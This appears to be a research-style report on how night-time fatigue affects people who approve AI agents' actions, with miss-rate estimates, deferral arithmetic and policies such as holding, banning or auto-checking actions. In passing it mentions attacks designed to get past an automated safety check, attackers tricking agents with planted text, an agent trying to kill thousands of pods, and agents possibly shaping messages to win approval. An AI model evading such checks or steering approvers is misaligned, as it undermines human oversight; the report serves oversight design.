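An accident rate depends on both how often danger arises and how well people deal with it. If dangerous situations were 20% rarer at night, an accident ratio of 1.36 would mean that workers' failure rate per situation was 70% higher (1.36 / 0.8 = 1.7). If dangerous situations were 36% more common, the same ratio would mean that workers were no worse at dealing with them. A miss rate measures only the share of dangerous actions that people fail to catch, so estimating it requires separate evidence.

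The ratio also depends heavily on what researchers measure. In *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance*, Narciso, Barela and colleagues (2016) tested 20 sleep-laboratory technicians before and after a 12-hour night shift. Their average reaction time rose by 13%, while lapses of attention rose by 425%. According to *A well-rested scalpel*, sleep loss makes surgeons' technical performance 11% to 32% worse in simulators, but only about a third of clinical studies find more complications when surgeons are tired.

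Even a ratio of misses doesn't transfer directly between people with different daytime miss rates. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out rare signals, offers a rough correction. Suppose that dangerous actions vary in how suspicious they look, following a bell curve, and that the approver refuses any that look suspicious enough. If tiredness makes them all look less suspicious by the same amount, s, measured in standard deviations, then:

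Night-time catch rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(daytime catch rate) − s)

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of cases below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. If s is 0.5, an approver who catches 90% by day would catch 78% at night, more than doubling their misses. An approver who catches 13.6% by day would catch 5.5% at night, increasing their misses by only 9%. The estimates below use this correction to apply each finding to an approver who catches 40% by day. The correction assumes that the approver's threshold for refusing stays the same at night, which may not be true.

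### A night-shift worker who has slept

The most relevant evidence comes from airport security, where a computer regularly shows staff X-ray images of bags with planted threats. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues analysed the work of 1,437 screeners at a European airport, including 82,251 responses to planted threats. The screeners caught 95% of the threats, and neither the type of shift nor the hour made a detectable difference. The share of harmless bags they flagged was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts than on standard morning shifts. Their speed varied with the body clock, as in laboratory studies.

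This is close to what a company would want to know about its approvers, and it suggests a k of about 1. But the night shifts started between midnight and 3 a.m., and the researchers assumed that screeners had woken about two hours before their shift. That makes them more like people who got up very early than engineers at the end of a long night. They also usually screened for only about 20 minutes before rotating to another position. An engineer reviewing an agent's plan has more to read and may not get such a break.

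*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) compares day and night readings that 32 radiologists made during off-hours work. They made clinically important errors in 2.0% of daytime scans and 3.0% of night-time scans. The night-time rate was therefore 1.5 times the daytime rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.1 if we treat each scan as independent. The error rate was 2.5% in the first half of a night assignment and 3.7% in the second.

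Comparing off-hours days with off-hours nights removes some of the usual staffing differences, but not the differences between patients. If the radiologists ordinarily missed 10% of serious findings, the correction would turn their ratio of 1.5 into a k of about 1.15 for our approver.

The first in a run of night shifts may be worse. *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment* reports that on their first night shift, people became less able to tell targets from other items, especially when the search was difficult. A k of 1.1 seems a reasonable best guess for a night-shift worker who has slept, with a range of 0.9 to 1.3. A difficult change late in a first night shift belongs near the top of that range.

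### A day worker who is still up

For someone awake since morning, the evidence conflicts more. Neuroscience News' *Science underestimated dangerous effects of sleep deprivation* describes an experiment on keeping one's place in a series of steps. In the evening, participants made errors 15% of the time after an interruption. The next morning, those who had stayed up all night made errors about 30% of the time, while those who had slept did about as well as before. An engineer who pauses while checking an agent's diagnosis to answer a colleague faces a similar problem. After the correction, the doubled error rate gives a k of about 1.3.

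The sleep-loss studies pooled by Lim and Dinges give a rough cross-check. If we treat the average losses as values of s, the small loss in reasoning gives a k of about 1.1 and the large increase in lapses gives about 1.4. Lim and Dinges warn that they had few reasoning studies and may have missed a real effect. On the other hand, most of the participants had been awake for more than 20 hours.

Some tired people keep their accuracy by slowing down. In *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance*, a randomised trial of keyhole surgery exercises, sleep-deprived surgeons took 192 seconds instead of 142 to move a set of pegs but made no more errors. But moving pegs is a practised manual skill, and an engineer can't rely on practice to judge an unfamiliar plan.

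The two experiments most like an approval gate found no harm to people's decisions about automated advice. Sonar operators accepted wrong cues about as often when tired as when rested, and the Berlin students checked their aid more carefully at night. The Berlin groups were far too small to support the k of about 0.14 implied by their one error against seven. A k of about 0.9 is plausible for a well-trained engineer who has been warned that the agent may be wrong, has a light workload and can do the check in seconds. For an approval that takes ten minutes of reading, or depends on noticing that the facts have changed, k is probably nearer 1.4. Approvals of live changes are more often of this second kind, so 1.2 is a better overall guess, with a range of 0.7 to 1.5.

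### An engineer who has just woken

This estimate is the least direct because no experiment on waking measured how often people miss dangerous proposals. The worst result comes from the planning exercise in which eight of ten newly woken officers failed, compared with three of ten by day. After the correction, that gives a k of about 1.6, which is probably too high for someone who only has to judge a plan.

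The tests at 5 a.m. by Clegg and colleagues point to a smaller effect. When another task was difficult, the early group missed 36% of the warning lights and the afternoon group missed 15%. After the correction, that gives a k of about 1.4. But the early group made no more diagnostic errors than the afternoon group, and waking people at night didn't make them stay closer to a suggested number. For an answer within five minutes of waking, 1.3 is a fair guess, with a range of 1.0 to 1.6. After half an hour most of the grogginess has usually gone, and the engineer is much like a night-shift worker who has slept.

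The table puts these estimates together. The last two columns apply the best guesses to approvers who are much worse or much better by day:

| Approver | k (range) | Missed at night, if 60% by day | If 86% by day | If 10% by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-shift worker who has slept | 1.1 (0.9–1.3) | 66% (54–78%) | 90% | 13% |
| Day worker, about 20 hours awake | 1.2 (0.7–1.5) | 72% (42–90%) | 92% | 17% |
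| On-call worker, first five minutes | 1.3 (1.0–1.6) | 78% (60–96%) | 95% | 22% |
| On-call worker, after half an hour | 1.1 (0.9–1.3) | 66% (54–78%) | 90% | 13% |

The ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals. The values of k apply only to an approver who misses 60% by day; for one who misses 10%, the same loss of ability gives a k of 1.3 to 2.2. Night work adds the most misses for a middling approver, who has some ability to lose and many borderline cases, but the proportional increase is largest for a good approver.

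### When is it worth waiting?

Deferral makes sense when a later approver would prevent more harm than the delay causes. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is dangerous, L the loss if it goes ahead, and D the cost of the delay. The expected costs are:

Decide now: p × L × night-time miss rate

Wait: p × L × later miss rate + D

Waiting is cheaper when:

p × L × (night-time miss rate − later miss rate) > D

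The difference in brackets is the added miss rate. Suppose one proposal in 200 is dangerous, approving a dangerous one would cost $1,000,000, and a newly woken engineer would miss 80% of dangerous proposals while a rested colleague would miss 60%. Waiting for the colleague is worth 0.005 × $1,000,000 × 0.2 = $1,000. If the proposal arrives at 3 a.m. and the colleague starts at 8 a.m., the company should wait only if the delay costs less than $200 an hour.

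Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| One proposal in 20 is dangerous | $10,000 |
| One proposal in 2,000 is dangerous | $100 |
| The loss is $10,000 | $10 |
| The loss is $10 million | $10,000 |
| The added miss rate is 0.06 (night-shift worker) | $300 |
| The added miss rate is 0.36 (top of the range for a newly woken engineer) | $1,800 |
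| The night-time approver misses 18 points fewer (bottom of the range for a day worker) | −$900 |

Assuming that one proposal in 200 is dangerous might be reasonable for routine changes, but opening a live database to the public is not routine. If it had a one in five chance of being dangerous, waiting until 8 a.m. would be worth $40,000, or $8,000 an hour. A company might well accept a slow web application overnight in return for that.

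A short wait can be worth more per hour than a long one. In the original example, giving the woken engineer half an hour would cut their miss rate from 80% to about 66%, which is worth $700. Waiting another four and a half hours for the rested colleague would add only $300, or about $67 an hour.

The rule leaves out the harm of wrongly refusing a safe action, and it treats a $1 million loss as exactly ten times as bad as a $100,000 one. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should be willing to wait longer.

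### What if the morning approver is overloaded?

The calculation assumes that the colleague who takes over in the morning has time to check the request. If a backlog raised that colleague's miss rate from 60% to 75%, waiting would be worth only $250, and at 80% it would be worth nothing. Anthropic's testers missed about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, waiting would add $750 to expected losses, before counting the cost of the delay.

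Deferred requests also leave reviewers less attention for the rest of the queue, and even a small effect of overload could cancel the benefit of rest. For the team that reviews 60 requests a day and receives another 18 overnight, holding all 18 until morning appears to gain $18,000, at $1,000 each. But if the extra work made the engineers miss five percentage points more of the dangerous actions among all 78 requests, and the stakes were the same for each, the added losses would be $19,500.

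It isn't clear how large that effect is in real work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" to mean that agents produce more than people can properly review, and warns that this can go unnoticed long before anything fails. Turan's simulation supports the same concern, but only because it assumes that reviewers tire. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found only four real-world studies of whether people miss more the longer they keep watch. In one, radar operators began to do worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but in another, 16 operators showed no decline. In the ROSTERS trial, though, extra patients seem to have outweighed the benefit of extra sleep.

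### The assumption that matters most

The estimated miss rate at night depends most on the approver's miss rate by day. A newly woken engineer's estimated miss rate is 22% if they miss 10% by day, and 95% if they miss 86% by day. For any one approver in this range, being newly woken adds between 8 and 18 percentage points.

p and L usually matter more than k in deciding whether to wait, because their plausible values differ by factors of 10 or 100. The probability of danger, p, is especially hard to estimate. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe, so p would differ by a factor of about two depending on whose judgement the company used. Whatever the values of p and L, waiting helps only if the later approver will review the action better than the night-time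 one.

A company could replace these estimates with its own miss rates by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If the true rates were 60% by day and 78% just after waking, about 100 planted requests in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 60% to 66% would take about 1,000 in each. The company can't estimate p from planted requests, because it decides how many to plant. To estimate p, someone has to review a sample of the agent's real proposals and work out which were dangerous.

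## Should AI agents have less freedom at night?

AI agents should have less freedom at night to take some actions. A company should usually hold a risky change until morning if waiting would do little harm and a better approver will have time to look at it. Making agents ask for more approvals overnight is a weaker idea, because the extra requests go to the people least able to judge them. Attacks and outages also happen at night, so a blanket ban on agents acting can do more harm than a tired approver would.

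### Three kinds of restriction

"Less freedom" could mean that an agent needs approval for more actions, has to hold some actions until morning, or can't take some actions at all. In the database example, the agent might have to page the engineer before restarting the web application, which it can restart on its own during the day. It might have to hold its proposal to open the database until 8 a.m. Or it might be unable to open the database to the public network overnight, even with approval.

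Each restriction relies on a different person's judgment. Extra approvals rely on whoever is awake or can be woken, and delaying an action until morning relies on the morning's approver. A ban relies on whoever wrote the rule. That person probably wrote it in office hours with time to think, but without knowing the details of the particular fault.

Companies already use versions of all three, though they rarely vary the rules by time of day. After its AI agents caused outages, Amazon's retail arm began requiring senior engineers to sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter. An essay on the blog tianpan.co argues that agents should hold most messages to people until daytime. In its example, an agent correctly refunded a duplicate charge at 3:14 a.m., and the customer woke up, assumed someone had stolen their card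 details and reported fraud to the bank. As for bans, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents.

### Extra approvals can make the night less safe

Suppose that an agent proposes ten high-risk actions in a night, of which one in 20 is dangerous, and takes 40 low-risk actions, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. Only the high-risk actions need approval, and the approver catches 30% of the dangerous ones. On an average night, the approver therefore catches:

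10 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.15 dangerous actions

Now suppose the company makes the agent ask about all 50 actions. The approver gets five times as many requests, but the expected number of dangerous actions among them rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. To catch more than the previous 0.15, the approver needs a catch rate above 27.8% (0.15 ÷ 0.54). The previous rate was 30%, so if the extra requests lower it by more than about two percentage points, the approver catches fewer dangerous actions than before. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate fell by about 12 points over a long session.

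The spacing of the requests matters too. If they arrive together, the engineer may start approving them without reading them carefully. If they arrive an hour apart, the engineer may wake for each one and answer it while still groggy, and the broken sleep will make the next awakening worse.

Ignoring reviewer fatigue can easily lead to the opposite conclusion. Turan set the penalty for letting a forbidden action through at 50 times the penalty for bothering a reviewer with a safe one. With no allowance for fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent the reviewer almost everything. Asking less often was safer only when the simulated reviewer could tire.

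Fewer prompts don't guarantee careful answers, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about which kinds of action an agent could take without asking, had to ask about or could never take. They saw fewer prompts about actions that overstepped the task than participants using the other designs, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and 15 had run automatically.

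Requiring more approvals makes sense when a rested person is already on duty and has few requests to answer. Amazon's rule also brings in a more experienced approver, which could be worth the extra step during the day, but at 3 a.m. that senior engineer is probably asleep.

### Restricting agents by the clock

The simplest rule would restrict agents between fixed hours, such as 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Software can apply it without judging how tired anyone is, and an engineer can't make an exception because they want to go back to bed. This helps because people who are short of sleep often don't notice how impaired they are. An engineer facing an angry manager will also find it easier to point to a fixed rule than to defend a personal decision to wait.

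A rule based on the time of day also addresses a risk unrelated to tiredness. If an agent makes a bad change at 2 a.m., it could do damage for hours before anyone looks, whereas colleagues or customers may notice the same change within minutes at 2 p.m.

But the time is only a rough guide to how alert the approver is. When it is 3 a.m. in London, a colleague in Singapore may be halfway through the morning. A night-shift worker who slept until the evening is probably no worse an approver at 1 a.m. than a day worker who got up at 6 a.m. is at 10:30 p.m., yet the rule restricts the agent only for the night-shift worker. A fixed cut-off could also lead an engineer to rush, approving a change at 10:55 p.m. that needed another half-hour of checking.

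### Going by the approver's condition

A company could instead consider who is answering and how alert they are, which a rule based only on the time of day ignores. Sleep inertia fades quickly, so giving an engineer woken at 3:00 until 3:30 to decide could provide most of the benefit of waiting for a rested colleague.

It is hard to measure how tired someone is, however. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how people's acceptance rates shift as they tire. But a rising rate could also mean that the agent's proposals have improved, and an on-call engineer may answer too few requests in a week to give a reliable rate. Tracking engineers' sleep would be intrusive, and they would have a reason to hide a bad night if admitting to one meant handing work to a colleague.

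The same paper recommends checking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as the user tires, since either change could encourage approval. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a good reason to keep data about an approver's fatigue away from the agent.

Cruder information avoids most of these problems. A company already knows whether someone is on shift or on call, when their shift started and how many minutes ago they answered the page. This won't show who slept badly, but it distinguishes an engineer who has just woken up from a night-shift worker. The company still has to decide what to do when the only person available is unfit to approve anything.

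### Going by reversibility and stakes

Others would base an agent's freedom on what the action could do, regardless of the hour. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect.

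The main argument for this approach is that actions vary far more in the damage they can do than approvers vary in how often they miss problems. Being newly woken might add 18 percentage points to someone's miss rate, while one dangerous action could easily do 1,000 times as much damage as another. Daytime review is also poor enough that deleting a customer database should have extra protection even at 3 p.m.

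Basing approval on an action's stakes can also reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined, and rates them as the most mentally demanding safeguard for users. For example, it proposes letting an agent read project files freely but requiring approval before it runs a command that changes system files.

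This only works if the company classifies actions correctly. On Turan's deliberately difficult set of actions, catching every dangerous action with the risk scores meant flagging nearly every safe one too. Broad categories cause a similar problem. In the experiment with user-written rules, three categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it. Allowing such a category would let the agent overstep, and forbidding it would stop the agent from doing its job.

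Ignoring the hour altogether also seems like a mistake. The value of waiting for a better approver rises in proportion to the possible loss, so the approver's condition matters most for the high-stakes actions that this approach sends to a person. A company can use the stakes to decide which actions need a person's approval, then use that person's condition to decide when they should answer.

### Relying on automated checks

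Automated checks don't get tired, so they are an obvious choice for the night. Anthropic's check blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers did, in sessions of any length. The check also lets agents work while everyone is asleep. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning.

Anthropic gives examples of damage the check has prevented inside the company. In one long session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and delete unfinished training jobs that were using hundreds of chips. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

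Yet Anthropic advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. One engineer at Gusto, a software company, lets the automated check handle most of his sessions but verifies every action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure.

This advice seems odd given the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, but it is probably meant for a different kind of reviewer. Unlike the testers, the Gusto engineer is responsible for the systems and knows them well, including things that aren't in the agent's records.

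The check's remaining errors are also more serious on a live system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the check, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it.

The advice doesn't mention the time of day, so a company could follow it by waking an engineer at 3 a.m. to click Approve, and gain very little. If a review's value comes from the reviewer's knowledge and care, the company should hold the change for someone who can offer both, unless the delay would do too much harm.

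An agent running unattended may also need human approval. If the check blocks it three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. Overnight, the agent would either sit idle until morning or page someone about a task that had already set off repeated warnings.

### What can go wrong while an agent waits?

Attackers seem to prefer the hours when a rule based on time of day would restrict agents. In *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos on attacks it investigated, attackers deployed 88.1% of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) outside business hours (8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday). Those outside hours make up 70% of the week, so the hourly rate of ransomware deployment was about three times as high outside business hours as during them. Of 321 attacks with a known starting time, 37.1% began between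 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than twice the share we'd expect if attacks were spread evenly over the day.

Sophos sells round-the-clock monitoring, and most of its cases come from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. Still, any long wait is risky because the attacks are fast. Attackers typically took 3.4 hours after breaking in to target the system that manages a company's user accounts. An attacker who got in at midnight could be targeting that system by 3:30 a.m., hours before an agent that has to wait until 8 a.m. could respond.

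Damage can also speed up during the wait. If an attacker takes over one more server each hour from 3 a.m., waiting until 8 a.m. lets the attacker take five. If the number of infected servers instead doubles each hour, one becomes 32 by 8 a.m. A company that estimates the harm from delay using only the first hour could badly underestimate it.

Night-time rules should therefore treat an action that limits damage, such as disconnecting an infected server, differently from one that deletes data or opens up access. But disconnecting a healthy server causes an outage, and an attacker might trick an agent into doing it. Even tianpan.co, which recommends that agents wait by default, calls a blanket rule of waiting for business hours dangerous. It says agents should act or wake someone immediately for outages, security incidents and data loss, and that this list should be short so that people keep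 taking the alerts seriously.

Banning an agent from an action doesn't have to stop a person from taking it. Claude Code's automated check should never approve certain actions, including sending private code to outside services, but users can still run the commands themselves. Typing a command takes more thought than clicking Approve, which may help at 3 a.m., although a tired engineer could also mistype it.

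### The morning backlog

In the morning, reviewers will have to check the code that agents wrote overnight as well as the actions that were held. Gupta (2026), in *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, found signs that AI had written the whole change in 0.86% of pull requests in February 2025 and 27.6% in April 2026. Gupta co-founded Greptile, which sells automated code review, and the figures come from its customers.

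The best evidence on reviewers' workload comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, who studied 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Review changed as follows:

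| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so the lighter review caused no obvious jump in serious mistakes. But He and colleagues point out that many defects and incidents don't lead to a reversal. Reversing a change may also come too late if an agent has already acted on a live system.

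Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on data from 22,000 developers, found that as teams went from their lowest to their highest use of AI, the typical wait for a first review rose by 156.6% and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells software for measuring engineering work, and its figures are correlations. Agents acting on their own initiative opened less than 1% of the pull requests, so the delays mostly reflect developers using AI tools, not agents working overnight.

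*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public projects, by contrast, the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same share as for human work. However, the only reviewer was often the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on how researchers count those cases. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no visible human review on 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, though people may have read some without commenting.

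None of these sources reports agents' overnight work separately, so the size of the morning backlog is unknown. A backlog could undermine a policy of waiting until morning, since reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied approved most of their extra work without comment.

A second essay on tianpan.co suggests limiting overnight work to what people can review the next day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. For example, an engineer who has two hours for reviews and spends ten minutes on each can handle 12. If the agents leave 12 pull requests, the engineer has no time for actions held for approval. New code can usually wait another day, so it makes sense to limit the number of pull requests and keep some time free for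 changes to live systems.

### When is each policy the better choice?

The best policy depends on who is available and how much a delay would cost:

| Policy at night | Better choice when |
|---|---|
| Require more approvals | A rested person who knows the system is on duty and has few other requests |
| Hold actions until morning | Delay is cheap, a mistake would be hard to undo, and the morning approver has time to check |
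| Forbid actions | The action is almost never right, and a person can still take it in an emergency |
| Rely on automated checks | The action is routine and easy to undo, or damage is growing too fast to wait for a person |

Whether these policies cover an action should usually depend on its stakes. A clock rule is a reasonable way to decide when they apply in a small company where everyone works similar hours in one time zone. It is also a sensible fallback for a company that can't yet tell its risky actions from its safe ones, provided emergencies are exempt. A company with night shifts or offices on several continents would do better to go by who is on duty and how recently they woke up.

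In the database example, the company could forbid the agent from opening the database to the public overnight, and the application still wouldn't have to stay down until morning. The agent could propose the stricter fix, which allows connections only from the application's own addresses, and the engineer could take half an hour to wake up and check it. The private connection, which takes longest to build, can wait for the security team.

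## How can an approval system take account of the hour?

An approval system can use the time of day and how recently the approver woke up to decide who should answer a request and when. If a request can wait, the system should usually hold it until morning rather than wake someone. If it can't wait, a newly woken engineer should start with a temporary fix that is easy to undo. Some industries already vary people's duties by time of day, but their rules mostly limit working hours and don't cover the first minutes after waking.

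### Duty limits for pilots and reactor operators

How long a US airline pilot can work depends on when the duty period starts. The limits in eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, apply to flights without relief pilots. These are some of them, in hours:

| Start of duty | One or two flights | Seven or more flights |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight–3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 |
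| 5:00–5:59 a.m. | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7:00–11:59 a.m. | 14 | 11.5 |
| 5:00–9:59 p.m. | 12 | 9 |
| 11:00–11:59 p.m. | 10 | 9 |

A pilot who reports at 8 a.m. can be on duty until 10 p.m., but one who reports at 1 a.m. has to finish by 10 a.m. These limits still allow pilots to fly during the circadian low, since one who starts at 5 p.m. can still be working at 5 a.m.

The start times follow the pilot's body clock. Under the main rule, reproduced in Syfert's *14 C.F.R. § 117.13*, pilots who haven't adjusted to a new time zone use the local time of the last place they were adjusted to, and lose 30 minutes from their limit. A company's night-time rule should work the same way, so that 7 p.m. in San Francisco counts as 3 a.m. for an engineer who flew in from London yesterday.

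eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* sets the same limits for US nuclear plant workers whatever the time of day. They can work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. They normally need 10 hours off between shifts and a 34-hour break in any nine-day period. An operator who starts at 11 a.m. can therefore work until 3 a.m.

Unscheduled work from home, such as giving technical help by phone, doesn't count towards the limits if it adds up to no more than about 30 minutes in a break. An expert who takes a 20-minute call at 3 a.m. has therefore officially had an unbroken rest. This exception would be a bad one to copy for on-call approvers, because a software company's records would then leave out most of the approvals that newly woken engineers give.

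The nuclear limits also cover only some workers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, industry representatives argued that a tired person's mistake in some jobs was very unlikely to cause an accident. For example, when an engineer calculates the load on an emergency generator, a second engineer checks the work and a third person approves it. Regulators therefore narrowed the rule. By the same reasoning, a company should put its tightest limits on approvers whose decisions take effect at once, without another check.

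During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC was prepared to exempt individual plants from the limits if they managed fatigue in other ways. A night-time rule for agents also needs an emergency exception, which should require a substitute safeguard, such as a second approver.

### Change freezes and Google's incident limit

Software companies often use change freezes, periods when engineers make only urgent changes to live systems, for example over a holiday. A company could apply the same idea to its agents every night. Google's *Being On-Call* describes a milder version, in which on-call engineers can review software releases and low-priority alerts during business hours, and respond to urgent pages at any time. Changes pile up during a freeze, however, and if ten go live together at 8 a.m., it is harder to tell which one caused a fault.

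Google also aims for no more than two incidents per 12-hour on-call shift. Each incident takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing a report. Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)* calls this sort of cap a "fatigue limit", but the number is based on workload rather than measurements of fatigue. The limit would allow incidents at 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. on the same night, which would badly disrupt an engineer's sleep.

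Agents make the number of incidents a less useful measure, because one incident can produce a dozen approval requests. If an agent does most of the investigation, an incident might take two hours instead of six, which could tempt a company to allow six incidents per shift. It would be better to limit how many times a night the system can wake someone, because a faster agent doesn't make waking up any easier.

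If a service is large enough, Google prefers to split the team between sites in different time zones so that nobody has to work nights. It recommends at least eight engineers for a single site, or at least six at each of two sites, a minimum of 12 in total. It also notes that coordinating two sites takes extra effort.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's rules on human oversight of AI don't mention fatigue or working hours. Article 14 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which is the only human weakness the article names.

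Oversight must also suit the system's "context of use". A regulator could argue that a system used overnight needs arrangements for tired overseers, but the article does not specifically require them.

The article requires two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt.

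Most agents that repair software, such as one that fixes an ordinary company's web application, probably fall outside these rules because they would not usually count as high-risk. That category includes certain systems used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

Article 14 doesn't apply to anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then only have to comply if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

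A European standard will add some of the detail. The draft, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias, but no heading on fatigue. DIN accepted comments until 7 October 2026, so the final version may differ. A company that tests its overseers for automation bias could easily run the test at night as well as by day.

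### The first half-hour after waking

The 2023 framework by Kovac and colleagues deals directly with people who have just woken up. It lists ways to avoid sleep inertia altogether, then ways to make it milder, then ways to prevent mistakes while it lasts. Four of the measures translate well to approval gates:

| Measure | How practical, according to Kovac and colleagues | Version for an approval gate |
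|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 minutes after waking before non-urgent work | Usable, with some limitations | The Approve button stays locked for 30 minutes |
| Stagger sleep so that someone is always awake | Usable, with some limitations | Two on-call engineers split the night |
| Prepare before going to sleep | Usable, with few or no limitations | The engineer reads and updates a short note on live systems |
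| Double-check critical tasks | Usable, with few or no limitations | A checklist or a second person |

A 30-minute delay lets most of the grogginess pass. Kovac and colleagues think this may be impractical for every call, so they suggest it only for those that aren't urgent. Firefighters gave a car crash as an example of an urgent call and a fallen tree blocking a road as one that could wait. They also said that sleep inertia can feel worse on non-urgent calls, because there is no rush of adrenaline. If so, a delay would help most on those calls.

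When firefighters stagger their sleep, the one who is already awake drives while the others wake up on the way. Two engineers could similarly split the night, with one covering 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. and the other 3 a.m. to 7 a.m. The second engineer should get up at 2:30 to avoid taking over just after waking. However, both engineers lose sleep even on a quiet night.

Firefighters lay out their clothes before bed to prepare for calls. An engineer could prepare in a similar way by spending five minutes reading about what the agents are working on and which systems are off limits. In the database example, a note saying that the security team had closed public access that afternoon would give the engineer the fact they most need at 3 a.m.

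Marine pilots ask the ship's captain to repeat navigation commands aloud, which exposes misunderstandings. An approval screen could provide a similar check without a second engineer by asking the engineer to type the name of the system and what the change will do. Typing these details is harder to do half asleep than clicking a button, although someone can still type the right name without thinking about the consequences.

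Kovac and colleagues call the framework preliminary, and few studies have tested such measures in real work. Most research on managing sleep inertia comes from emergency services, where people travel to an incident together. An engineer answering from bed has no journey during which to wake up and no teammate to notice that they are slow. Equipment isn't an easy alternative either. In one home trial, bright light after waking modestly improved alertness and working memory but made people worse at a visual task, possibly because the light interfered with the task.

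### A policy for eight situations

These measures can be combined with what earlier sections found about stakes and delay. The table below covers actions that are reversible or irreversible, urgent or able to wait, and approvers who are awake or have just woken:

| Proposed action | Example | Approver awake | Approver just woken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, urgent | Let only the application's own addresses reach the database | Act | Make a temporary reversible fix, then decide after 30 minutes |
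| Reversible, can wait | Give a slow reporting tool more memory | Act | Hold until morning |
| Irreversible, urgent | Switch to a standby database that lacks the last few minutes of orders | Require two people | Pass to a colleague in another time zone |
| Irreversible, can wait | Delete old backups to free up space | Hold until morning | Hold until morning |

"Awake" here means on shift after a proper sleep, or woken at least 30 minutes ago. A developer who has been up for 20 hours fits neither column, because another half-hour won't help. They should make a temporary fix if necessary and pass the decision on.

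An action is reversible only if someone can undo its effects as well as restore the original setting. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents on industrial data, suggests asking whether anything outside the platform will act on the result before anyone can undo it. Opening a customer database to the public fails this test because outsiders could copy the data before anyone closes access again.

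The company should also decide in advance what counts as urgent. If the agent could label its own requests, an attacker who tricked it could get a dangerous action treated as an emergency. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules to classify risk, with the time of day as one possible input, because text planted by an attacker could mislead an AI model. For example, a fault might count as urgent when more than 5% of customers can't log in.

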